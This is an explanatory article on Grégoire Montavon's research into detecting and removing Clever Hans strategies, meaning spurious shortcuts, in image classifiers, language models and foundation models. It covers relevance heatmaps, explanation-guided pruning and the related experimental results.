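# Grégoire Montavon's later work on detecting and removing Clever Hans strategies

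## What is a Clever Hans strategy, and why can test accuracy miss it?

A machine learning model follows a Clever Hans strategy when it makes correct predictions using features that have no lasting connection with the task. For example, an image classifier might recognise horses by a copyright tag in the corner, which works only as long as horse pictures carry the tag. Grégoire Montavon, a machine learning researcher in Berlin, holds that a high score on test data cannot rule out such a strategy, and that a person should also examine explanations, which describe how much each input feature contributed to a single prediction.

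Three lines of work follow from that position. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, weaken the parts of a network that are not used when it processes examples a user has approved, in the hope of removing flaws that nobody has observed. *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025) extends the search for these strategies to models trained without labels, including the large pretrained "foundation models" that other developers build on. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, alter images until a classifier's prediction changes, have a teacher judge the altered images, and retrain the classifier on them.

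Montavon earned his doctorate at the Technische Universität (TU) Berlin. According to an announcement by the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD), he has been a professor at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, since April 2025, and his group there develops explanation methods for medical experts. Nearly all the results are joint work, especially with Klaus-Robert Müller's machine learning group at TU Berlin and with the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute.

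### The horse and the copyright tag

The original Clever Hans was a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof, and in 1904 a commission of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or was out of his sight. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. He was reacting to the questioner's unconscious cues, and *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* lists head jerks and body orientation among them. As long as the questioner knew the answer and stood in sight, more correct answers could not have shown whether Hans was doing arithmetic or reading cues.

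Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, including Montavon, found the same pattern in an image classifier (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, 2019). They compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs with twenty kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small image patches statistically and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

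The older Fisher vector classifier and the neural network performed almost equally well on horses, with average precision (a measure of how reliably a model ranks pictures of the right kind above the rest) of 80.45 and 81.60 per cent. Across all twenty classes, the Fisher vector classifier trailed by twelve points, at 59.99 against 72.12 per cent, and it scored only 47.60 on cows and 49.58 on sheep. In hindsight its score on horses looks suspicious, but nobody could have told from these numbers that it was relying on a copyright tag.

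The team found the tag using heatmaps, images that show how much each region contributed to the prediction. The regions marked for the neural network were on the horse and rider, while those for the Fisher vector classifier were mostly in the lower left corner, over a small source tag. The team then checked the data and found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures, in both the training and test images. The tagged pictures all came from one online repository of horse photographs. The benchmark's users had overlooked the tags for almost a decade.

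Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the suspicion by editing images. After they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output stayed virtually the same. They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse.

The classifier scored about 80, and four in five horse pictures had no tag. For many of those, it relied on hurdles and other show-jumping scenery, which is also a Clever Hans strategy. Retellings tend to oversimplify the case. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), for example, says that the classifier identified horses almost perfectly because of the tag.

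### How a prediction becomes a heatmap

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which researchers at TU Berlin and Fraunhofer introduced in 2015. LRP starts from the model's output score and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. At each step a neuron hands its share of the score down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the layer above, and Rⱼ is the share that neuron j holds, then

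Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Nothing gets lost on the way down, so the shares of all input features add up to the prediction: Σᵢ Rᵢ = f(x).

A toy network has two inputs, "horse outline" and "tag", both present with the value 1. Hidden neuron A receives 1 from the outline and 3 from the tag, so its activation is 4. Hidden neuron B receives 1 from the outline and 2 from the tag, so its activation is 3. The output counts A once and B twice, which gives a horse score of 4 + 6 = 10. To trace this score back to the inputs, we split each neuron's contribution in proportion to what it received from each input. A's 4 splits into 1 for the outline and 3 for the tag, and B's 6 splits into 2 and 4. The outline's total is 3 and the tag's is 7, which again add up to 10 and show that most of the horse score came from the tag.

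The sum rule fixes only the total, so 5 and 5 would satisfy it as well as 3 and 7. The 3 and 7 are informative because of the rule used to split the total, and LRP has several such rules. For the Fisher vector classifier, Lapuschkin and colleagues had to spread some shares evenly over whole image patches, so its heatmaps are coarser than those of the neural network, though still sharp enough to pick out a corner.

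Someone still has to look at the heatmaps, and a dataset may yield thousands. The 2019 paper introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to group similar ones. SpRAy shrinks every heatmap to a common size (20 by 20 cells in the main experiments) and links each one to its most similar neighbours. It then applies spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvalues of a matrix describing the links to estimate how many nearly separate groups there are. Each group adds an eigenvalue close to zero, so the number of eigenvalues before a jump in the sequence gives the number of groups. A person can then review a few clusters instead of every heatmap.

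For the Fisher vector classifier's horse images, SpRAy produced four clusters: horse and rider, a tag in upright pictures, a tag in wide pictures, and hurdles with other riding scenery. Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate these groups, because a tag that covers few pixels barely affects how similar two photographs are. SpRAy groups images by what the model used to classify them.

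SpRAy also revealed a flaw in the neural network, which until then had seemed the sounder of the two models. The network accepted only square pictures, so the team's software filled the missing strips by repeating the pixels at the edge. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced plain blue bands, and the network had learned to use these bands as evidence of an aeroplane. When the researchers made the pictures square in other ways, the aeroplane score fell on average, and it fell most when they filled the strips with random noise. They had missed this flaw when they earlier checked heatmaps for all twenty classes by hand.

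### Why held-out data cannot settle the matter

In *Learning Objectives, Clever Hans, and Explainable AI*, a lecture given in Berlin in September 2024, Montavon (2024) explains the general reason why such flaws survive testing. He starts with the goal of training. Inputs x and correct answers t follow some true distribution p, and the ideal model is the function f with the lowest expected loss, ∫ ℓ(f(x), t) dp(x, t), where ℓ is the loss for answering f(x) when the truth is t. Developers don't know p and have only N examples, so they minimise the average loss on those examples, (1/N) Σₖ ℓ(f(xₖ), tₖ).

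A function can do well on that average by memorising the examples and then fail on new ones, which is called overfitting. If the examples are independent draws from p, developers can limit overfitting by restricting the search to a set F of functions that resist memorising, such as classifiers that keep a wide margin between the classes. They then check the result on held-out data, which was not used in training. According to Montavon, this often narrows the gap between training error and true error significantly, and established theory supports it. Nothing in the lecture contradicts the use of held-out accuracy to test for overfitting.

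The difficulty arises when the examples come from a distribution that differs from the true one, which the slides call q and p respectively. Held-out examples from the same collection also come from q. Many functions fit such data equally well, but only some will work under p, and we can't tell which from the data. Preferring wide margins may even miss the true boundary. Montavon calls this case "Hard to choose F without human intervention", and for real photographs he calls it hard to choose F at all. Explanations help here because they involve the user. Someone who knows what a horse is can reject a function that fits the data by relying on a tag.

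An example with two features illustrates the problem. Let x₁ be 1 when a picture shows a horse, and x₂ be 1 when it has a tag. In the collected data, every horse picture has a tag and no other picture does. Model A outputs "horse" when x₁ = 1, and Model B outputs "horse" when x₂ = 1.

| Picture | Share of held-out set | Share in later use | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse with tag | 50% | 25% | right | right |
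| No horse, no tag | 50% | 25% | right | right |
| Horse without tag | 0% | 25% | right | wrong |
| Tag without horse | 0% | 25% | right | wrong |

Both models score 100 per cent on the held-out set, but in later use Model A still scores 100 per cent while Model B drops to 50 per cent. They would still tie on a held-out set a thousand times larger, because the collection contains no pictures on which they differ.

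The wide-margin rule, a safeguard against overfitting, does not prevent the flawed strategy here either. With training pictures at (1, 1) and (0, 0), the boundary with the widest margin is x₁ + x₂ = 1, and an untagged horse falls exactly on it. If the tag is the more conspicuous feature, with the value 3 where it is present, the widest-margin boundary becomes x₁ + 3x₂ = 5. An untagged horse then scores 1 and is classified as not a horse, while a tagged car scores 9 and is classified as a horse.

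Real correlations are seldom this perfect, but they can mislead in the same way. Bender and colleagues warn that when training and validation data come from the same pool, both may contain the same spurious correlation, which makes validation accuracy a poor measure of true accuracy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the same reason why average accuracy overstates how well models generalise. In medicine, *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites work by Haynes and colleagues, who covered the lungs in chest X-rays and found that some COVID-19 classifiers performed no worse, which means those classifiers were relying on something outside the lungs.

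### Insufficient, helpful, sufficient

Montavon argues that accuracy is not enough and that explanations help, but he does not claim that explanations are enough on their own.

The two-feature example shows that test accuracy can miss a Clever Hans strategy when the test data share the spurious correlation. If the test set instead contained untagged horses and tagged cars, Model B would score 50, and no heatmap would be needed to expose it. Pfungst exposed Hans in the same way, by testing him under conditions where the cue was no longer tied to the answer. The researchers who covered the lungs also used this approach. Lapuschkin and colleagues concede that judging a model by its behaviour on test data is "theoretically valid", but object that in practice an input has far too many possible variations to try, and real test sets are often small and unrepresentative.

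The case for explanations is that they help a person decide which variation to try. The copyright tag is good evidence for this, since people suspected the tag after seeing the heatmap and confirmed the suspicion by editing the pictures. The 2019 paper goes further. It says that "we need to go beyond predictive performance measures", and it treats the long neglect of the tag as clear evidence that analysing models by observation alone does not work. That conclusion is too strong, because the episode shows only that people had not run the right test. They might have found that test another way, such as by looking more closely at the data.

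Montavon argues that explanations are not enough. In the lecture, he points out that a single heatmap can mix valid and invalid features. Linhardt and colleagues, including Montavon, state that a model that passes inspection by explanation may still be unsafe to deploy, because the examples that would reveal its flaw may be missing when the expert looks. In their example, a user receives the horse classifier from a third party and has only untagged pictures to check it with. The predictions are right and the heatmaps lie on the horses, so the user approves a model that will call a cat a horse when the picture carries a tag.

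## How can a flaw be removed before anyone has seen it?

Most repair methods start from a visible error, and the user with the untagged horse pictures has none. Some methods need pictures that contain the spurious feature. Others need group labels, which record whether each example contains it. Linhardt and colleagues point out that methods that correct detected flaws leave the model unchanged when given only clean pictures. The tags would be visible in the original training data, but the third party may not share that data, or there may be too much of it to go through.

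Linhardt and colleagues propose explanation-guided exposure minimization (EGEM), which requires no knowledge of the flaw. It weakens every part of the network that is barely active on the approved examples, whether that part serves a legitimate purpose or a Clever Hans strategy.

### Deriving the pruning rule

Let θᵒˡᵈ stand for the parameters of the model the user received and θ for those of the repaired model. R(x, θ) is the explanation for input x, written as a list of numbers. EGEM looks for the θ that minimises

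E[ ‖R(x, θ) − R(x, θᵒˡᵈ)‖² + Ωₓ(θ) ]

where E is the average over the approved examples. The first term keeps the explanations close to what they were. The second, Ω, measures exposure: how strongly the model would respond to features if they appeared, including features that the approved examples lack. Minimising this directly is impractical for a deep network, because the explanations themselves depend on the parameters in complicated ways.

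The derivation therefore takes one layer at a time. It uses explanation methods, LRP among them, in which the contribution passing between neuron i and neuron j in the layer above has the form

Rᵢⱼ = aᵢ ρ(wᵢⱼ) dⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from i to j, and ρ is an increasing function with ρ(0) = 0 (in the simplest case, ρ(w) = w). The term dⱼ accounts for everything from neuron j upwards, and the derivation treats it as constant. In the toy network with the horse outline and the tag, the tag contributes 4 through hidden neuron B, which is the product of the tag's activation (1), its weight to B (2) and B's weight in the output (2).

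For each weight, the task is now to minimise

E[ (aᵢ ρ(wᵢⱼ) dⱼ − aᵢ ρ(wᵢⱼᵒˡᵈ) dⱼ)² + λ (ρ(wᵢⱼ) dⱼ)² ]

where λ sets how much exposure counts. The activation aᵢ appears in the explanation term but not in the exposure term, and the method depends on this. If neuron i never fires on the approved examples, weakening its connections changes no explanation and still lowers exposure.

Write u for ρ(wᵢⱼ) and u₀ for its old value. Neither depends on the data, so both come out of the average:

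E[aᵢ²dⱼ²] (u − u₀)² + λ E[dⱼ²] u²

At the minimum the derivative is zero, so E[aᵢ²dⱼ²](u − u₀) + λE[dⱼ²]u = 0. Solving for u gives u₀ times a factor between 0 and 1. For the versions of ρ used in LRP, scaling ρ(w) by such a factor is the same as scaling w itself, which gives

wᵢⱼ = E[aᵢ²dⱼ²] / (E[aᵢ²dⱼ²] + λE[dⱼ²]) · wᵢⱼᵒˡᵈ

If aᵢ and dⱼ are statistically independent, E[aᵢ²dⱼ²] equals E[aᵢ²]E[dⱼ²], and E[dⱼ²] cancels. What remains is the same for every connection leaving neuron i:

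cᵢ = E[aᵢ²] / (E[aᵢ²] + λ)

The user runs the approved examples through the network, records the activations, and from then on multiplies each neuron's output by its cᵢ. The network needs no retraining. In convolutional layers, which apply the same detector at every position in an image, all positions share one factor.

Suppose λ = 0.1 and a neuron that responds to horses has a mean squared activation of 4 on the approved pictures. Its factor is 4/4.1, so it keeps 98 per cent of its signal. A tag neuron with a mean squared activation of 0.01 has a factor of 0.01/0.11, so it keeps 9 per cent. If a tagged cat then drives the tag neuron to an activation of 2, the next layer receives 0.18.

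### What the explanations contribute

The explanations no longer appear in the final formula. The factor cᵢ depends only on activations, and the user's approval affects it only through the choice of examples.

That choice can still matter. Suppose one approved picture in ten carries a tag that raises the tag neuron's activation to 2. The neuron's mean square activation is then about 0.4, and it keeps 80 per cent of its signal instead of 9 per cent. A user who notices heatmaps highlighting the tag and discards those pictures would restore the stronger pruning.

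The main experiments did not test this use of heatmaps, because no user judged any. The researchers themselves kept pictures with the spurious feature out of the clean data, and they treated every remaining picture that the model classified correctly as approved. A close precedent also uses no explanations. It comes from work on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model. According to *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), the 2018 method Fine-Pruning removes the neurons with the lowest average activation on clean data and then trains the remaining ones further. EGEM's results therefore support weakening what a model does not use on clean data, but they are much weaker evidence that explanations add anything.

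### Pruning directions instead of neurons

A single neuron often contributes to several strategies. If horses and tags activate the same neurons, EGEM keeps those neurons, so the tag still has an influence. Linhardt and colleagues therefore added a variant, PCA-EGEM, which uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. It expresses the activations a in these directions as hₖ = Uₖᵀ(a − ā), where Uₖ is the k-th direction and ā is the average activation on the approved examples. It multiplies each hₖ by cₖ = E[hₖ²] / (E[hₖ²] + λ) and converts the result back into ordinary activations.

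An example with two neurons shows the difference between EGEM and PCA-EGEM. Suppose both neurons have activation 5 on clean horse pictures and 1 on clean cat pictures, and the two kinds of picture are equally common. A tag raises one activation by 1 and lowers the other by 1. Each neuron has a mean square of 13, so with λ = 0.1, EGEM keeps 99 per cent of both activations and almost all of the tag's effect remains. In PCA-EGEM, the direction in which both activations rise together has a mean square of 8, and 99 per cent of it is kept. PCA-EGEM removes the direction in which one rises while the other falls, because clean pictures don't vary that way and its mean square is zero. A tagged cat picture with activations 2 and 0 therefore ends up with about 1 and 1, the same as a clean cat picture.

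This works only as long as the tag moves the activations in a direction that the clean pictures hardly use.

### The image experiments

In each experiment, Linhardt and colleagues took a model with a known Clever Hans strategy and gave the repair methods only pictures without the spurious feature. They used 700 correctly classified pictures per class, repeating some where a class had fewer. They then measured accuracy on clean test pictures and on a poisoned version of the same pictures, with the feature added to every picture of every class, so any drop in accuracy comes from the added feature.

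| Task | Spurious feature | Affected class | Share of that class's training pictures with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | three-pixel mark in a corner | 8 | 70% |
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2019) | coloured patch | melanocytic nevus (a mole) | 1.5% |
| Cartons against crates, envelopes or packets (ImageNet) | watermark and web address | carton | 43.8% |
| Mountain bikes against tandems (ImageNet) | grey frame | mountain bike | 2.8% |

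They compared EGEM and PCA-EGEM with three other repairs. "Retrain" continues training the whole network on the clean pictures. "Ridge" relearns only the last layer, using the correct labels. "RGEM", which the team devised for comparison, also changes only the last layer, but preserves the original model's outputs while shrinking the weights.

On the digits, the original model lost about 30 per cent of its accuracy when every picture had the mark. The two pruned models scored almost the same with and without it. But this was an easy task, as every repair brought accuracy on marked pictures to within 4 per cent of the original model's accuracy on unmarked ones. The pruned models also lost slightly more accuracy on unmarked pictures than the other repaired models did.

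The skin lesions were harder, and no method completely removed the patch's influence. Only PCA-EGEM raised poisoned accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and it did so without losing clean accuracy. Retrain improved clean accuracy but left poisoned accuracy almost unchanged, because training on pictures without patches did little to change how the network responded to patches. This is the paper's best evidence that pruning gives users a benefit that further training on the same clean data would not.

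The results on ImageNet were mixed. PCA-EGEM was the most robust method on two of the three carton tasks, while Retrain did best at telling cartons from envelopes. On the mountain bike task, no method improved poisoned accuracy. The frame had only a small effect on the original model, and the researchers suspect that the damage to useful features outweighed the gain from reducing that effect. These tasks used publicly distributed networks, so the models did come from a third party, but each task had only 100 distinct test pictures, plus mirrored copies. At an accuracy of 80 per cent, a sample of 100 has a standard error of four points, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

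The comparison with RGEM also does not show whether preserving explanations works better than preserving outputs. RGEM could change only the last layer, and Linhardt and colleagues suspect that this limited its performance. In the skin-lesion and mountain-bike networks, the activations for clean and poisoned pictures were easiest to tell apart in the early layers.

In a further test on the digits, the team replaced the corner mark with other spurious features: blur, a missing lower part of the digit, or a shift in colour. Plain EGEM lost accuracy on all of these, while PCA-EGEM's accuracy stayed consistently high. The corner mark had changed the activations of relatively few neurons, which may be why plain EGEM could handle the mark.

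### Film reviews and blond hair

Linhardt and colleagues also tried PCA-EGEM on text. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, after adding the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion." to a quarter of the positive reviews. When they added it to every test review, accuracy fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. After they pruned the model using 2,000 reviews that lacked the sentence, it scored 88.8 per cent on the same test. Pruning lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.4 to 90.1 per cent. DistilBERT splits "unrefined" into pieces, one of which is "fine", and the model had responded mainly to that piece. The flaw did not develop when they left "unrefined" out of the added sentence.

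Pruning gains 38.8 percentage points on reviews that contain the sentence and loses 2.3 on the rest. If a share p of later reviews contains the sentence, the overall change is 38.8p − 2.3(1 − p) percentage points, which is positive when p exceeds 5.6 per cent.

In all these experiments the researchers knew the flaw, although the pruning did not use that knowledge. Their work with CelebA, which contains 202,599 portraits of celebrities, comes closer to removing a flaw that nobody has seen. They trained a classifier that detected blond hair with 93 per cent accuracy, and pruned it using 200 pictures of each class. To simulate a user's approval, they accepted a picture only if at least 75 per cent of the LRP relevance fell within a fixed area where they expected hair. They looked for changes in the model's strategy only after pruning.

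The original model treated shirt and suit collars as evidence against blond hair, and the pruned model did so much less. Recall, the share of blond people the model finds, rose substantially for men and for people with neckties or goatees, while overall recall hardly changed. The team also covered the bottom of the portraits with an image of a wall and ran the original model again. Recall rose for the same groups, which supports the idea that the collars had been lowering it.

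Recall fell for blurred pictures and people in hats. Their hair is hard to see, and the original model had probably relied on features that often accompany blond hair, such as lipstick. The model seldom needed such cues for the approved examples, so PCA-EGEM removed its reliance on them. Precision, the share of people labelled blond who really are, often moved opposite to recall, so in some groups recall rose but the model also wrongly labelled more people blond.

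### What pruning can damage

PCA only roughly separates useful features from spurious ones. Where they overlap, pruning may damage the useful features or leave the spurious ones in place. Linhardt and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest finer ways of separating directions. BIFOLD's *Publication Highlight* on the paper also lists sparing useful neurons as a goal for further work.

Researchers who know which feature they want to remove face the same difficulty. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), pruning 40 of 512 neurons linked to plasters, rulers and reddened skin raised a skin-lesion model's accuracy on clean pictures, but the model remained highly sensitive to these artefacts. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), by contrast, suppressing an artefact's direction in the network made the model more robust to the artefact but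 significantly reduced its accuracy on clean data, because the direction overlapped with useful ones. When the researchers used a direction that they had separated from the others, the model did well both on clean data and on data with the artefact.

*Reactive Model Correction* (2024) proposes suppressing a feature only when needed, because permanent suppression tends to harm performance on clean examples. This would not help EGEM's user, who does not know which feature should trigger the correction.

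Pruning can also weaken rare but valid features, because the pruning factor measures how much the approved examples use a neuron, not whether that use is legitimate. Suppose a real symptom appears in one approved picture in a thousand and drives its neuron to an activation of 2. The mean square is then 0.004, so with λ = 0.1 the neuron keeps 4 per cent of its signal, less than the 9 per cent the tag neuron keeps.

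More approved examples usually help. Linhardt and colleagues repeated their experiments with between 25 and 700 pictures per class. Small samples often raised accuracy on poisoned data but tended to lower it on clean data, because they did not cover all the useful features. The researchers suggest adding generated examples to the approved data. They also suggest comparing the original and pruned models after deployment, which might reveal harm like that to people in hats.

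### How much to prune

The user can measure how much pruning lowers accuracy on clean data, but can't measure its benefit without examples that contain the unknown feature. As a rule of thumb, Linhardt and colleagues propose choosing the strongest pruning that lowers accuracy on held-out clean data by no more than 1 to 5 per cent. They used 5 per cent in their experiments.

To avoid choosing a separate λ for every layer, they set a single number α between 0 and 1 and prune later layers more strongly. In layer l of L, the average pruning factor may be at most

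τₗ = 1 − (1 − α)(l − 1)/(L − 1)

This limit falls from 1 in the first layer, where it requires no pruning, to α in the last. For the blond-hair classifier, the 5 per cent rule led to α = 0.01.

On most datasets, increasing the permitted loss at first narrowed the gap between clean and poisoned accuracy, or kept it small, and later lowered both. The point at which both began to fall varied. On the digits, the 5 per cent rule lowered accuracy by about 4 per cent on both clean and poisoned pictures, whereas a rule that allowed no loss would have removed the flaw without reducing accuracy. The researchers also arrived at the 1 to 5 per cent range from experiments in which they could see the poisoned accuracy. A user with a new model cannot check in this way whether the range suits it, and if the model has no hidden flaw, any accuracy lost to pruning brings no benefit.

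### Later work

No outside group appears to have published a test of EGEM. Bender and colleagues, including Montavon, list it among explanation-based methods that "have not yet fully delivered their potential", but they tested two other methods of that kind. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, from TU Berlin, compared five correction methods but did not include EGEM. It found that methods could not be tuned reliably when the validation data contained few examples that broke the spurious correlation, which is relevant to EGEM because its user has no such examples.

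Montavon's more recent work includes a method that corrects the training data instead of the network. In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) call reducing a model's reliance on such shortcuts "an open challenge". They describe each image as a combination of small patterns, remove the patterns that make up an artefact, and train a new model on the cleaned images. On handwritten digits with three kinds of artificial mark, the new models came within 0.7 percentage points of models trained on unmarked data. The user with the third-party horse classifier could not apply this method, because they have neither access to the training data nor an artefact that someone has already located.

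## Do models trained without labels have the same flaw?

The third party that supplies the horse classifier may have built it on a foundation model, trained on huge collections of data without labels for any particular task. The foundation model turns each input x into a representation Φ(x), a list of numbers, and the developer trains a small downstream model on those numbers. If the representation holds a lot of information about copyright tags and little about horses, every downstream model trained on it is limited in the same way.

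Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, including Lukas Ruff, Wojciech Samek, Müller and Montavon, looked for Clever Hans (CH) effects in image foundation models and anomaly detectors. Their 2024 paper, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. In BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, Montavon calls for a re-examination of how foundation models learn, so that they "do not contaminate their downstream supervised models with CH effects".

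One of the study's downstream models, a linear classifier for chest X-rays, makes the inheritance easy to follow. Its score for a new X-ray x is

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ ⟨Φ(x), Φ(xᵢ)⟩ + θ

where the xᵢ are training X-rays, the αᵢ are learned weights and θ is a constant. The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which measures how similar two representations are. The classifier therefore compares each new X-ray with ones it has already learned from. If two X-rays are similar mainly because both carry printed text, its answer will tend to depend on text too. Training can find weights that ignore the text, but only if the training data reward this and the representation holds enough information about the lungs.

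### Explaining why two images are similar

A foundation model gives no diagnosis or class name for a heatmap to explain. Kauffmann and colleagues instead explained why it represents two images as similar. They used BiLRP, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation that Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, developed with Montavon:

BiLRP(x, x′) = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

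Here Φₖ is the k-th number in the representation. For each image, LRP divides this number among the image's features. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every share from one image by every share from the other, which gives a table of feature pairs. BiLRP adds these tables over all k.

Suppose the representation is a single number. In one X-ray, printed text contributes 3 to it and the lung contributes 1, for a total of 4. In another, text contributes 2 and the lung 1, for a total of 3. The similarity is 4 × 3 = 12, which BiLRP splits as follows:

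| | Text in second X-ray (2) | Lung in second X-ray (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Text in first X-ray (3) | 6 | 3 |
| Lung in first X-ray (1) | 2 | 1 |

The text–text pair accounts for half of the similarity and the lung–lung pair for only a twelfth. Eberle and colleagues proved that the entries add up to the similarity score in a common type of network without bias terms (constants added inside neurons). They also tested BiLRP on a network that counted matching digits in two six-digit sequences, where they knew which pairs should matter. BiLRP came closer to identifying those pairs than three simpler methods.

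The same paper found Clever Hans effects in a similarity model built on an image classifier. The model rated neighbouring video frames as highly similar, which suggested it could follow a moving athlete. BiLRP traced part of the similarity between frames of a footballer to a stationary corner flag. In a golf video, it traced part of the similarity to a small red object in the grass.

### Chest X-rays

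PubMedCLIP is a medical version of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images from the internet with their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues count CLIP as unsupervised because captions, though a form of supervision, are not labels for a task. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations of X-rays. The X-rays came from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection that predates the pandemic and a more varied GitHub collection that contained both positive and negative cases.

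The classifier's accuracy, averaged equally over positive and negative cases, was 88.6 per cent. It classified every NIH image correctly but scored 75.2 per cent on the GitHub images, where it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negatives (40 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 23 to 59 per cent). In the pairs of positive X-rays the researchers show, BiLRP traced the similarity to text-like annotations. Heatmaps of the classifier also highlighted annotations, including marks in the upper right corner that counted as evidence against COVID-19.

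This case does not show how much of the flaw came from PubMedCLIP. All 272 positive training images came from GitHub, and 2,552 of the 2,720 negatives came from the NIH. Any classifier trained on these images could do better by recognising the source, even one built without a foundation model. The researchers report no such classifier for comparison.

### Trucks and fish

The experiments on ImageNet photographs include a supervised network for comparison. Kauffmann and colleagues trained downstream classifiers to tell apart eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish. Besides CLIP, they used SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn from images alone. Both methods make altered copies of each picture, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours, and train the network to give copies of the same picture similar representations.

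BiLRP showed that CLIP relied on a text logo in the corner when comparing two pictures of garbage trucks, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the trucks. On fish pictures, all three relied on the people holding the fish, and CLIP responded mainly to faces. The researchers then measured accuracy after adding a logo to every truck picture. For the fish, they selected pictures that contained people and reweighted the classes so that a person's presence was less useful for guessing the species.

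| Accuracy (per cent) | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish, people present | Fish, no people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised network | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

In the truck test, only CLIP lost more than a point. It answered "garbage truck" in 55.1 per cent of its errors on the altered pictures, compared with less than 15 per cent for the other models. Even with the logo, CLIP scored about as well as Barlow Twins and better than SimCLR.

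The fish result is harder to interpret, because every model also scored below its overall score on pictures without people. If the two groups were a simple split of the test set, the overall score would lie between theirs, so some of the drop must come from how the researchers selected or weighted the pictures. Barlow Twins still did 5.5 points worse with people present than without, while the supervised network did 2.3 points better. For SimCLR, the errors are more informative than the drop. More than 70 per cent of the errors that SimCLR and Barlow Twins made on pictures with people were guesses of one of the six species that people most often hold in the original data, compared with 55.4 per cent for the supervised network.

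The supervised network's scores may also have been steadier partly because it had already learned to classify these trucks and fish from ImageNet's labels.

### Defects that disappear when images improve

Kauffmann and colleagues found a different kind of flaw in anomaly detectors, which learn what normal examples look like and flag whatever differs. They used MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of industrial products in which the training pictures show no defects. Their simplest detector, D2Neighbors, gives a new picture x the score

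o(x) = softminⱼ ‖x − uⱼ‖²

where the uⱼ are the normal training pictures and softmin is a smooth version of the minimum. A picture scores high if its pixels differ a lot from even the most similar normal pictures. The team studied the five of fifteen product categories on which this detector did well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood.

Pixel heatmaps mostly covered the real defects but also gave some weight to the background. To find out why, the researchers split the score by frequency as well as by pixel. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe fine grain. They inserted a "virtual layer" that converts the picture into frequencies and back again, which leaves the detector's output unchanged but lets LRP stop halfway. If the vₖ are the frequency patterns, then

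‖x − u‖² = Σₖ (vₖᵀ(x − u))²

If two pixels differ from a normal picture by 3 and 1, the squared distance is 9 + 1 = 10. The low-frequency pattern adds the differences and the high-frequency pattern subtracts them, each scaled by 1/√2. They contribute 4²/2 = 8 and 2²/2 = 2, for the same total of 10.

The real defects showed up mainly in the middle frequencies. At high frequencies the detector responded to specks on pills, the grain of wood and the hairs of toothbrushes. The researchers then shrank the photographs with a better method, which smooths away the fine noise the original method left. The detector's average F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects caught, fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent. Without the noise, all the anomaly scores dropped, and many defective products no longer reached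 the threshold for an alarm.

PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares small patches using features from a pretrained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Its largest drop was on toothbrushes, from 0.89 to 0.64.

### Repairing the base model

Kauffmann and colleagues prefer to repair the base model. Developers could instead correct each downstream model, for instance by resetting the threshold for an alarm, but they would have to repeat the work for every new task. The repairs target flaws the researchers had already identified, whereas EGEM prunes unknown ones.

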